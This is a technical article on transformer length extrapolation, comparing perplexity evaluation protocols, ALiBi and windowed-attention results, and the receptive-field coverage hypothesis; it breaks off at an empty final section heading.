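# Receptive-field coverage and length extrapolation in transformers

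## Length extrapolation and how it is measured

Length extrapolation is a language model's ability to keep predicting text well when the text is longer than the sequences it was trained on. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, an architecture introduced by Vaswani and colleagues in 2017. A transformer's formulas don't fix the length of its input, but its performance can depend heavily on that length. Some transformers trained on sequences of 512 tokens start to deteriorate a few dozen tokens past that point, while the performance of others remains steady at 15,000. *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation* (Veisi, Amirzadeh and Mansourian, 2025) still described length extrapolation as often difficult for transformers.

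*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for the difference. It proposes that a model extrapolates when its training sequences are at least as long as its receptive field, the stretch of preceding text that actually influences its predictions. This condition is called coverage. Testing the idea requires measuring extrapolation, but the published measurements disagree. The same method improves with length in one paper and gets worse in another, on the same kind of data.

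### Attention and position

Each token enters a transformer as an embedding, a list of d numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For the token at position m, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query q_m, a key k_m and a value v_m. It then scores position m against every position n:

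s(m, n) = q_m · k_n / √d_head + b(m − n) if n ≤ m, and −∞ if n > m

A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

a(m, n) = exp s(m, n) / Σ_i exp s(m, i)

o_m = Σ_n a(m, n) v_n

Here d_head is the number of dimensions per head, which is 64 in the models of Chi and colleagues (12 layers, 12 heads, d = 768). The term b is a positional bias, a number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens; the plain transformer has none. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and passes the result on. After the last layer, another softmax converts the vector at position m into probabilities for token m + 1.

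The −∞ in the first formula is the causal mask. It gives every later token a weight of exactly zero, so each prediction depends only on text to its left. A single pass over L tokens therefore yields L predictions, the first with one token of context and the last with L. Adding text on the right doesn't change the earlier predictions.

The product q_m · k_n does not directly encode the two tokens' positions, so most transformers add a positional scheme. Absolute schemes add a different vector for each position to the token embedding before the first layer. If these vectors are learned, a model trained on sequences of up to 512 tokens has none for position 513. Vaswani and colleagues used sinusoidal vectors, which a formula defines for every position, but on longer sequences the model still has to process vectors that did not appear in training. Relative schemes modify the attention scores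 according to the distance m − n. The survey *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (2023) sorts them into two main families. The rotary family rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The other family is named after the T5 model and uses the bias b. It includes ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, with a different fixed slope in each head.

### Why anyone trains on short sequences

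Attention computes a score between each token and every earlier token, so the number of scores grows with the square of the sequence length. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) measured the effect on training speed in *Train Short, Test Long*, the paper that introduced ALiBi. Using a 247-million-parameter transformer with sinusoidal positions, one GPU trained on 28,500 words per second with sequences of 512 tokens and 15,300 with sequences of 3,072. Evaluation takes less compute because it needs no gradients, so a model that trains on short sequences and works on long ones would save much of the compute. Their 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, slightly outperformed a sinusoidal model trained on sequences of 2,048 when both were evaluated on 2,048 tokens, and it needed 11% less memory.

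"Outperformed" here refers to perplexity, the standard score for language models. Take the probability p_i that the model gave to the token that actually came next, for each of N predictions, and compute

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ_i log p_i )

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the right token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

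Length extrapolation means that perplexity stays stable or falls as the test length L_ex grows past the training length L_tr. Definitions vary slightly. Press and colleagues ask that a model "continue performing well", and Chi and colleagues ask that perplexity stay at least as good. In *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023) require that the perplexity at any test length n differ from the perplexity at the training length by no more than a small fraction δ.

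All three definitions allow a model to keep its perplexity flat either by using distant text well or by ignoring it. For example, if a transformer gives zero weight to everything beyond the last 512 tokens, its perplexity will never rise however long the input, and it satisfies Qin's inequality for any δ, yet deleting the older text would not change its predictions. The blog post *Transformer Upgrade Path* argues that extrapolation is pointless if it gives up long-range dependence, since one might as well truncate the text, though a model that can process long inputs without breaking down has practical uses even if its effective memory is short. Showing that perplexity stays flat and showing that distant text improves prediction require separate evidence, and whether an experiment can tell them apart depends on how it scores the predictions.

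### Three ways to score a long text

The protocol that takes the least compute cuts the text into consecutive, non-overlapping segments of L_ex tokens, runs the model on each segment separately and averages over all the predictions. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a context window of 2,048 tokens. The first pass takes tokens 0 to 2,047 and predicts tokens 1 to 2,048. The second pass takes tokens 2,048 to 4,095, and the third takes the rest. In the second pass, the model predicts token 2,049 from token 2,048 alone, although the document contains more than two thousand earlier tokens.

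A sliding window avoids this. After the first pass, the window advances by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride. The model processes the overlapping tokens again, but only its predictions for the new tokens count. With a stride of 1, each later pass adds one prediction, which uses the whole window as context. In the notation of *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), each token x_i gets the probability P(x_i | x_{i−K}, …, x_{i−1}), where K is the same for all tokens except those at the start of the document. For eight words and a window of four, non-overlapping segments take two passes and the sliding window takes five. The gap is far wider on real corpora. Qin and colleagues timed both methods over a range of window sizes and found the sliding window 44 times slower.

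Chi and colleagues used a third protocol, scoring only the last token of each of 1,000 segments from the evaluation data. They then changed the number of preceding tokens that the model received and scored the same 1,000 tokens again. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, also track a model's predictions as the available context grows, but they do so to find out which parts of the context matter. As a test of extrapolation, Chi and colleagues' protocol is close to a sliding window with stride 1, since every scored token has the full context length being tested. It needs far fewer passes, but each perplexity is based on only 1,000 predictions.

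### The early token curse

The first predictions in a non-overlapping segment have almost no context, so they are poor. Press, Smith and Lewis named this the "early token curse" in *Shortformer* (2020). It raises perplexity at every segment length, but more when segments are short, because a larger share of predictions fall near the start of a segment. For example, 10% of predictions have 100 tokens of context or fewer when segments are 1,000 tokens long, compared with 5% when they are 2,000 tokens long.

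Suppose a model's average loss is 3.5 on the first 100 predictions of a segment and 2.9 on all the others, however much longer the context gets. By construction, text more than 100 tokens back does not lower this model's average loss.

| Test length | Predictions with at most 100 tokens of context | Average loss | Perplexity, non-overlapping segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 3.020 | 20.49 |
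| 1,000 | 10% | 2.960 | 19.30 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 2.930 | 18.73 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.906 | 18.28 |

Perplexity falls by more than two points across these lengths, but a sliding window with stride 1 would give 18.17 at every one of them, so the fall is not evidence that the model uses thousands of tokens of context. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* points out that the same bias distorts comparisons between models, because a model with a longer input limit has fewer segment beginnings, where tokens are predicted with little context.

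### ALiBi on Wikipedia text

Press and colleagues faced this ambiguity with their own method, ALiBi. They trained models on WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of English Wikipedia, and first scored them on non-overlapping segments. The model with a training length of 512 improved steadily as the segments grew. The model might have been finding patterns that span more than 512 tokens, which is plausible in a corpus whose average article has about 3,600, or the longer segments might only have been reducing the early token curse. In an appendix, they scored the same models again with a stride of 1.

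| Test length | Non-overlapping segments | Sliding window, stride 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 19.73 | 17.98 |
| 1,024 | 18.81 | 17.92 |
| 1,536 | 18.50 | 18.20 |
| 2,048 | 18.48 | 18.28 |
| 3,072 | 18.40 | 18.30 |

From 512 to 3,072 tokens, one column improves by 1.33 points while the other worsens by 0.32. The difference between the columns is 1.75 at 512 tokens, which is how much the early tokens worsen the score at that length, but only 0.10 at 3,072. Press and colleagues themselves concluded, with some hedging, that ALiBi might not use any more context past its training length than it did in training.

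The causal mask makes it possible to check that nothing else is going on. The first 512 predictions in a segment of 1,024 tokens are the same as those in a segment of 512 that starts at the same place. The loss at 1,024 is thus the average of two halves, and the first half is (apart from the luck of where the segments fall) the loss at 512. Subtraction gives the second half, the predictions with 513 to 1,024 tokens of context:

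log PPL(second half) = 2 log PPL(1,024) − log PPL(512)

With 18.81 and 19.73, this calculation gives 17.93, close to the stride-1 perplexities of 17.98 and 17.92 at the two ends of that range. The same reasoning gives 18.16 for predictions with 1,025 to 2,048 tokens of context and 18.24 for those with 2,049 to 3,072, also close to the stride-1 column. The non-overlapping results therefore contain the slow rise too, but a larger fall caused by averaging hides it.

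In this corpus of Wikipedia articles, text more than 512 tokens back appears to carry useful information. An ALiBi model trained on sequences of 3,072 tokens reached a perplexity of 16.96 at that test length with stride 1, against 18.30 for the model trained on 512. Some of the gap may come from other effects of training on longer sequences, but probably not all of it. The model trained on 512 tokens keeps its perplexity roughly flat at longer test lengths but does not use the information in the more distant text.

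Averaging can also hide worse predictions at longer contexts. On a much larger mixed corpus, the 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model with a training length of 512 had a non-overlapping perplexity of 9.79 at 512 tokens, 9.30 at 1,024 and 9.54 at 2,048. Subtracting the contribution of shorter contexts gives a perplexity of 8.83 for predictions with 513 to 1,024 tokens of context and 9.79 for those with 1,025 to 2,048. Perplexity therefore rises by 0.96 between these two groups, but the published average rises by only 0.24 from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens.

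A collapse in performance at longer lengths is visible under any protocol. The perplexity of the sinusoidal model trained on 512 tokens rose from 18.35 to 204 at a test length of 1,024 with stride 1, and it also rises sharply, though less, with non-overlapping segments. The choice of protocol affects the conclusion only when the changes in perplexity are small, as they usually are for ALiBi.

### Opposite results on code

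Two later papers tested ALiBi on GitHub source code from the collection that Gao and colleagues released in 2020, both with a training length of 512. Qin and colleagues found that perplexity fell as test length increased, while Chi and colleagues found that it rose. The last column of the table applies the subtraction from the Wikipedia example to Qin's figures, so its values are valid only if those figures come from non-overlapping segments.

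| Test length | Qin and colleagues | Chi and colleagues | Qin's figures, newly added half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.25 | 2.83 | |
| 1,024 | 2.12 | 2.97 | 2.00 |
| 2,048 | 2.07 | 3.01 | 2.02 |
| 4,096 | 2.05 | 3.01 | 2.03 |
| 8,192 | 2.05 | 3.01 | 2.05 |

Qin and colleagues extended the test to 9,216 tokens, where the figure was still 2.05. Chi and colleagues scored fixed final tokens, and in a footnote they reject non-overlapping segments because of the early token curse. Qin and colleagues explain the difference between non-overlapping and sliding evaluation at length, but never state which one they used for their results by test length.

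Circumstantial evidence suggests that Qin and colleagues evaluated their models on non-overlapping segments. They trained and ran the models in fairseq, a toolkit for sequence models. According to fairseq's *Command-line Tools*, its evaluation program has an option that guarantees each scored token a minimum amount of context, and the default is zero. Press and colleagues' instructions for their own code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, set this option to zero for non-overlapping evaluation and to the segment length minus one for a window that slides one token at a time. Qin and colleagues would therefore have had to change the default to use a sliding window. Their timing comparison is also consistent with non-overlapping segments, since ALiBi took 27.18 units of time, almost the same as non-overlapping inference at 26.95, while the sliding window took 1,195.

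Qin's perplexity drops by 0.13 when the test length first doubles, then by 0.05, 0.02 and 0 with each further doubling. A shrinking share of tokens predicted from little context would produce a similar curve, since that share halves with every doubling. Rapidly diminishing returns from distant text could do the same, so the shape of the curve is only a weak further hint. But if the segments did not overlap, the last column of the table follows from the published figures, and it shows the newly added predictions getting slightly worse as their context grows, from 2.00 to 2.05. Rounding in those figures could shift each value by about 0.015, which is too little to erase the rise. Under that assumption, Qin's falling numbers and Chi's rising ones reflect the same behavior.

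The protocol cannot explain the difference in perplexity at 512 tokens, where Qin's figure is 2.25 and Chi's is 2.83. Qin's should be higher, because non-overlapping segments include the badly predicted early tokens. Both teams used 12 layers and 50,000 training updates, but Qin and colleagues trained on 128 sequences per update and Chi and colleagues on 32, so Qin's models processed four times as much text. Perplexity per token also depends on how a tokenizer splits code, so the two figures are not directly comparable unless both teams split it the same way. These differences could well affect how steeply ALiBi's performance declines past the training length. Chi's perplexity rises by 5% between 512 and 1,024 tokens alone, more than the whole rise in the last column. Chi's figures are also averages over five training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1, which is not small compared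 with a total increase of 0.18, although scoring the same tokens at every length should cancel some of that noise.

The protocol gives a reason for the direction to flip, while none of these differences does. Press and colleagues got the same reversal on Wikipedia by changing only the protocol. Under Qin's definition, their own 9% fall departs further from stability than Chi's 6% rise, so a strict enough δ would fail the model that seems to improve and pass the one that gets worse. Rescoring Qin's trained models with a stride of 1 would show whether the improvement on code was real.

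## Windowed attention and the theoretical receptive field

For most transformers, researchers have to estimate by experiment how much preceding text influences a prediction. With windowed attention, the architecture alone sets an upper limit on that amount, so coverage is simplest to test in these models.

In windowed attention, each token attends only to the w most recent tokens, itself included. Chi and colleagues define it with a mask:

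s(m, n) = q_m · k_n / √d_head if m − w < n ≤ m, and −∞ otherwise

This mask blocks later tokens and every token at a distance of w or more. With w = 2, a token attends only to itself and its left neighbor. The same rule can be expressed as a positional bias that is zero for distances from 0 to w − 1 and −∞ for larger distances. The formula has no other positional term, so scores inside the window depend only on the tokens' vectors. *Longformer* (2020) used windows of this kind to process long documents because, with a fixed w, the number of scores grows linearly with text length instead of quadratically.

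### How far information can travel

Stacking layers lets a model with a window of w tokens use more than w tokens of context. For example, with w = 3 and three layers, the third layer at position 10 attends to the second layer's outputs at positions 8, 9 and 10. The second layer's output at position 8 draws on the first layer's outputs at positions 6, 7 and 8, and the first layer's output at position 6 draws on the embeddings of tokens 4, 5 and 6. Token 4 can therefore affect the prediction at position 10, although no head at position 10 attends to it directly. Reaching token 3 would take a fourth layer, so the prediction depends only on tokens 4 to 10, seven in all.

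The general formula comes from counting steps. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions, and a window of w positions spans w − 1 steps from its newest token to its oldest. If D_r is the greatest distance that information can have traveled after r layers, then

D_0 = 0 and D_(r+1) = D_r + (w − 1), so D_R = R(w − 1)

Adding the current token gives R(w − 1) + 1 tokens. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) derives the distance this way. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves by induction that the receptive field is exactly this block of tokens, with no gaps. The proof concerns transformers that run the same layer several times, but it also works for a stack of different layers.

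Most papers round the result to wR and call it the theoretical receptive field, which *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) defines as the maximum distance that information could travel through the model. The rounding error is large in the toy example (9 instead of 7) but small in real models. With 12 layers and w = 40, wR is 480 and the exact count is 469. The difference matters only near a threshold, such as when choosing the largest window whose receptive field fits inside the training length. For a 12-layer model with a training length of 512, that window is 42 by the rounded formula and 43 by the exact one.

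### Information in stored states

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in each layer to avoid recomputing them at every step. With windowed attention, it can delete them once they are too old for any head to attend to. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) describe a model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens that overwrites its oldest entries in this way. On a text of 32,000 tokens, this cuts the memory for stored keys and values by a factor of eight. They calculate that intermediate hops give the model a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens.

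A token can still influence later outputs after the model discards its keys and values. In the example with w = 3, a model at position 10 has discarded everything it stored for token 4, but it still holds the third layer's key and value for position 8, which it computed from vectors that contained information from token 4. If the model instead discarded all its stored states and recomputed them from tokens 8, 9 and 10 alone, that information would be lost.

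DeLise and Cromelin tested whether models can use information carried this way. They gave five open-weight models a prompt that contained a secret code followed by filler, and limited the stored states to the last 512 positions. Each model then chose the code from four possible tokens, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the code had just moved out of reach of direct attention, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B chose correctly in 100 of 100 trials, Mistral 7B in 97, Llama 3.1 8B in 82, and two small Qwen2.5 models in 47 and 32. Recomputing the last 512 tokens from scratch generally gave accuracy near 25% once the code was no longer among them.

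The effect weakens with distance. In a harder version of the test, the code lay 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window, and the instruction needed to recognize it lay further back. When less than a window of filler separated the instruction from the code, Glimmer averaged 95% and Mistral 54%. With at least a window of filler between them, they averaged 63% and 40%, and the other three models stayed close to chance. Only Mistral and Glimmer have windowed layers in their published designs. Training with windows may therefore teach a model to pass information along, but the five models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

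Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) found no such relay when they tested Mistral 7B in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*. They hid a five-digit key in filler text and asked the model to write it out. With its own window of 4,096 tokens, the model succeeded in all 72 trials with the key at most 4,089 tokens from the end and in none of the 62 trials with the key 4,098 or more tokens away. With the window switched off and the weights unchanged, the model retrieved the key at every tested distance in prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the mask caused the failure.

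The two findings probably differ because of the tasks. Picking one token out of four requires only partial information about the original, while writing out five digits requires all of it. The teams also used different variants of Mistral 7B and different window sizes. Neither result comes near the theoretical limit. With a window of 512 tokens and 32 layers, the theoretical receptive field is 16,353 tokens, but DeLise and Cromelin's codes were never more than about 770 tokens back.

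Both experiments test what a finished model can retrieve, but DeLise and Cromelin also used a smaller window than the models had in training, which can itself hurt performance. In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) note that pretrained models put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and that performance collapses when the window moves past them. They therefore keep the first four tokens permanently visible. Even then, Llama 3.1 8B with a window of 512 found a hidden fact in 100% of texts of about 500 tokens, but in only 69%, 34% and 19% of texts of about 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. A clean test of coverage requires the same window in training and evaluation.

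### The strict coverage argument

For a model of that kind, Chi and colleagues give a short argument that coverage guarantees extrapolation. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. A prediction depends only on the last R(w − 1) + 1 tokens.
2. It depends on them in the same way wherever they stand in the text.
3. The training sequences are at least as long as this field, so training includes predictions that use all of it.

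Processing a longer text therefore requires no new kind of computation beyond those used in training. The model does not use the extra tokens, and its perplexity remains the same as at the training length.

The first premise is the result derived above. The second holds because neither the mask nor the scores depend on absolute position, and it would fail for a model that added a different vector at each position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) supports the second premise with measurements of positional vectors, the part of a token's internal state that reflects its position. In a model with a window of 512, the number of distinct positional vectors grew by 512 with each layer, and all tokens beyond the theoretical receptive field shared the same positional vector.

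These two premises imply that perplexity levels off on long texts. Once a text is longer than the receptive field, adding tokens on the left cannot change the prediction for the last token, whatever the training length. Even a windowed model with random weights would have flat, though very high, perplexity on long texts. Training length determines how good the flat value is. If the receptive field fits inside the training length, perplexity has already leveled off at a length the model trained on. Otherwise, it may level off only at some greater length, and we can't tell from this argument how high it will be by then.

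Coverage in this sense is sufficient for extrapolation, but not necessary. A model whose receptive field exceeds its training length might still extrapolate without contradicting the argument.

### Six windows, one training length

Chi and colleagues trained models with windows of 40, 80, 100, 120, 160 and 320 tokens. Each model had 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and was trained at a length of 512 tokens. They scored each model on the same final 1,000 tokens at test lengths up to 8,192. The table gives perplexity on arXiv papers and omits the results at 4,096 tokens, which equal those at 8,192.

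| Window w | wR | Exact field | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 480 | 469 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 80 | 960 | 949 | 7.28 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 1,189 | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.03 | 7.02 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 1,429 | 6.77 | 8.90 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 1,909 | 6.41 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 3,840 | 3,829 | 6.04 | 178 | 202 | 202 |

Perplexity is flat in every row once the test length exceeds the receptive field, as the first two premises require. This is true even of the models that fail. The model with w = 320 stays at 202, over thirty times its perplexity at 512 tokens. The one visible change, from 7.03 to 7.02 for w = 100, is presumably due to floating-point rounding, since the predictions there should be identical. Differences of 0.01 elsewhere in the table are not meaningful either.

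The model with w = 40 is the only one that the strict argument covers, and it behaves as predicted. Its field of 469 tokens is only slightly shorter than the 512-token training sequences, so only the last 44 predictions in each sequence use a full field. It also has the worst perplexity of the six models at 512 tokens. Perplexity at that length falls with each wider window, from 8.27 to 6.04, because each head has more text to draw on. The widest stable window, w = 100, has a perplexity a full point higher than w = 320 at 512 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens its perplexity is 7, compared with 202 for w = 320.

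On OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, the same three windows are stable and the same three fail. Perplexity stays at 25.3 for w = 40, at 23.7 for w = 80 and within 0.1 of 23.1 for w = 100. For w = 120 it jumps from 24.0 at 512 tokens to 137 at 1,024. This is far worse than the rise from 6.77 to 8.90 on arXiv papers with an identical architecture, so the theoretical field can't be used to predict how bad a failure will be. Chi and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs in this experiment, but the web-text perplexities in their five-run comparison of positional schemes had standard deviations of around 3 points. Variation of that size could easily explain why w = 120 does slightly worse than w = 100 at 512 tokens, but not the jump to 137.

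It isn't obvious why the failures are so severe, since no head in these models ever attends to more than w tokens or to a distance that did not occur in training. However, the vectors it attends to do change on longer texts. With w = 320 and a training length of 512, the start of the sequence lies within the receptive field of every training prediction. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* found that positional information spreads outward from the first tokens, one window further with each layer. A model that always receives this signal in training may come to depend on it. On a long text, the signal would take more layers to arrive than in training, or would not arrive at all.

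### Stable windows that the argument does not cover

With w = 80 and w = 100, the fields are 949 and 1,189 tokens, about twice the training length, so the start of the sequence also lies within the field of every training prediction. Yet these models are stable, with perplexity that barely changes. Instability appears between fields of 1,189 and 1,429 tokens, whereas the strict argument implies that it should appear at 512. The pattern also holds at a longer training length. When Chi and colleagues retrained the model with w = 160 on sequences of 1,024 tokens, its perplexity became stable too, with a field (1,909 tokens) nearly twice the training length.

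The likely reason is that text near the far edge of the field has little influence. In the example with three layers and w = 3, only one of the 27 routes from the embeddings to the prediction starts at token 4, while seven start at token 7. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* adds that learning to use context several hops away is difficult. According to *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), the field that matters in practice grows much more slowly with depth than the theoretical one and is weighted toward recent tokens.

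Deng and colleagues estimate this under two simplified assumptions, neither of which fits the six windows. The first is that every head spreads its attention evenly over its window and nothing else carries information upward. Influence then forms a bell curve over distance. For w = 100 and 12 layers, the curve would center on 594 tokens back with a standard deviation of 100, putting about four fifths of the influence beyond the training length, so such a model should not be stable.

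Transformers also have residual connections, which pass each position's vector upward unchanged and add the attention output to it. Deng and colleagues model this as a weighted average in which the old vector keeps a share α, so every hop to another token multiplies the influence by 1 − α. With α = 0.95, influence drops to 1% at about 1.5 window widths, however many layers there are. That is roughly 150 tokens for w = 100, which would explain why that model was stable. But it is only 490 tokens for w = 320, so all six models should have been stable, and three were not. For the stability limit to fall between w = 100 and w = 120, α would have to be a little over 0.6, well below the range of 0.9 to 0.99 that Deng and colleagues call typical.

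Calculating the receptive field from the mask alone therefore overestimates it, and a plausible correction underestimates it. Chi and colleagues instead used gradients to measure influence in the trained models. They found that with w = 80 and w = 100, more than 99% of the influence came from the last 512 tokens.

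## The empirical receptive field and the coverage hypothesis

A model's empirical receptive field is the number of recent tokens that have nearly all the influence on its predictions. Chi and colleagues measure it with gradients and propose that a model extrapolates when its training length covers this field, even if the theoretical receptive field is longer. Both the gradient method and the distinction between the two fields come from image recognition research.

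### Receptive fields in image networks

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below, using a set of weights called a kernel. As with attention windows, stacking layers widens the region of the image that can affect a unit. With n layers and kernels k pixels wide, the region is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how much each pixel in that region affects the unit.

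Luo and colleagues measured a pixel's impact by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the derivatives for all pixels in one pass. They set the gradient to 1 at the chosen unit and to 0 at every other unit in its layer, then propagated these values back to the image.

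Pixels near the center of the region have the most impact because more routes lead from them to the output. For example, in a 12-layer network that processes a one-dimensional image with a kernel of two equally weighted pixels, the output depends on 13 pixels through 4,096 routes. Only one route starts at each end pixel, while 924 start at the middle one, and the middle seven pixels account for 96% of the routes. With more layers, the distribution approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12), where n is the number of layers and k is the kernel size. The region in use therefore grows with √n while the theoretical region grows with n, so the fraction in use shrinks as 1/√n. In test networks of different depths, Luo and colleagues found exponents of 0.56 for the size of the region in use and −0.43 for the fraction, close to the predicted 0.5 and −0.5.

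Luo and colleagues also trained a network to label the parts of street scenes. In theory, each of its top units could draw on a region 505 pixels wide. The region with appreciable impact was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, still less than a third of the theoretical width. The network had skip connections, the image-network counterpart of a transformer's residual connections, which they report make the field smaller.

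Luo and colleagues considered a small receptive field a defect because labeling a pixel correctly can require seeing the whole object. Among other remedies, they tried starting training with larger weights at the edges of each kernel. Chi and colleagues instead argued that a smaller field can help a language model extrapolate because the training sequences are more likely to cover it.

### Measuring the field in a language model

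Chi and colleagues' procedure takes a trained model and a text of L tokens:

1. Run the model on the text and take its prediction for the next token.
2. For each token m, compute g_m, the gradient of that prediction with respect to the token's embedding. In their models g_m is a list of 768 numbers.
3. Take the length of each gradient, ‖g_m‖, and divide it by the sum of all the lengths: s_m = ‖g_m‖ / Σ_n ‖g_n‖. The shares s_m add up to 1.
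4. Add up the shares from the most recent token backward: c_m = s_m + s_(m+1) + … + s_L. This running total is the cumulative normalized gradient.
5. Count how many recent tokens it takes for the total to exceed 0.99. That count is the empirical receptive field.

Step 2 can use either the probability of a given next token or its logarithm. The two gradients differ by a factor that is the same for every m, so it cancels in step 3.

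Here is the calculation for an invented text of eight tokens, with the most recent on the right:

| Position m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 12 | 20 |
| Share s_m | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Total c_m | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.910 | 0.800 | 0.500 |

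The total, summed backward from position 8, first exceeds 0.99 at position 3. Positions 3 to 8 hold six tokens, so the empirical receptive field is 6.

The formula that Chi and colleagues print for the last step, min{m | c_m > 0.99}, does not give this count. Since c_1 includes every share, it is always 1, and the smallest m that satisfies the condition is always 1. The intended quantity is

ERF = L − max{m : c_m > 0.99} + 1

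which gives 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 in the example. The mistake affects only the formula, since the fields they report are counts of recent tokens.

### The hypothesis and its first evidence

According to the coverage hypothesis, a model with training length L_tr keeps its perplexity stable at longer test lengths if its empirical receptive field does not exceed L_tr. Chi and colleagues draw this conclusion for windowed attention and ALiBi. They also rely on the converse when they attribute a model's failure to a field longer than its training length. The converse does not hold for transformers in general, because their own positional scheme, Sandwich, extrapolates with such a field. They explain that case separately.

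The argument for this version is looser than the one for the theoretical field. If the theoretical field fits inside the training length, older tokens have no effect on the prediction. They can still have a small effect if only the empirical field fits, and the definition doesn't guarantee that perplexity will be insensitive to it, so support for the hypothesis has to come from experiments.

Chi and colleagues used arXiv papers to measure the empirical receptive fields of their six windowed models, all trained on sequences of 512 tokens. Each model predicted the 2,048th token from the 2,047 before it.

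| Window w | Theoretical field (exact) | Empirical field | Empirical field in window widths | Stable past 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 469 | under 512 | | yes |
| 80 | 949 | under 512 | | yes |
| 100 | 1,189 | under 512 | | yes |
| 120 | 1,429 | 768 | 6.4 | no |
| 160 | 1,909 | 1,024 | 6.4 | no |
| 320 | 3,829 | 1,536 | 4.8 | no |

The hypothesis makes the correct prediction for all six models, including those with w = 80 and w = 100, which the strict argument did not cover. Among the three models that fail to extrapolate, those with longer receptive fields also have higher perplexity on long texts.

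Six correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because a wider window tends to enlarge the field and also makes failure more likely. Almost any quantity that increases with w would put the models in the same order. But the hypothesis also predicts the specific point at which models become unstable, when the field passes 512 tokens. The measured fields pass 512 between w = 100 and w = 120, where the failures begin.

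The measurements are also coarse. The three fields above 512 are all multiples of 256, so Chi and colleagues probably read them off their plots. If they rounded up to the next gridline, the field for w = 120 could be anywhere from 513 to 768 tokens. They do not say how many texts they averaged over, which matters because gradients vary between texts.

### Retraining with longer sequences

If a model fails because its receptive field exceeds its training length, training on longer sequences should fix it. The model with w = 160 had a receptive field of 1,024 tokens, so Chi and colleagues tested this by training a new model with the same window on sequences of that length.

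At test lengths of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, the new model had a perplexity of 6.2 on arXiv papers and 19.9 on OpenWebText2, while the model trained on 512 tokens had perplexities of about 67.5 and 236. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of six windows, because only the training length changed.

The flatness of the new perplexities is uninformative, however, because all these test lengths exceed the theoretical field of 1,909 tokens. Their low level, 6.2, shows that the collapse is gone, since it is slightly better than the 6.41 that the old model achieved on 512 tokens. Chi and colleagues give no result for the new model at 1,024 tokens, so a small rise just past the training length could have gone unnoticed.

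They also do not report measuring the field again after retraining. The 1,024-token field was measured in the model trained on 512-token sequences, and the new model's field may be different. Training on longer sequences let the new model learn from more distant text, which could have enlarged the field. The field could also have shrunk, since the first measurement came from a model that was already failing on long texts. If the new field were, say, 1,300 tokens, the model would be stable without coverage, which would be a counterexample to the converse. The experiment shows that sequences of 1,024 tokens were long enough to prevent the failure, but not that they covered the new model's field.

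A cruder rule that needs no gradients, that training sequences must be at least 40% as long as the theoretical field, fits the same results. The training length is 36% of the theoretical field for w = 120, which fails, and 43% for w = 100, which is stable. The rule would correctly classify all six original models and the retrained one, at 54%. Telling the two explanations apart requires models whose empirical field is less closely tied to the theoretical one. ALiBi models are candidates because their distance penalty has no hard cutoff, although *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* (2025) follows Chi and colleagues in describing ALiBi as having a restricted receptive field and behaving like windowed attention.

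### How far the measure can be trusted

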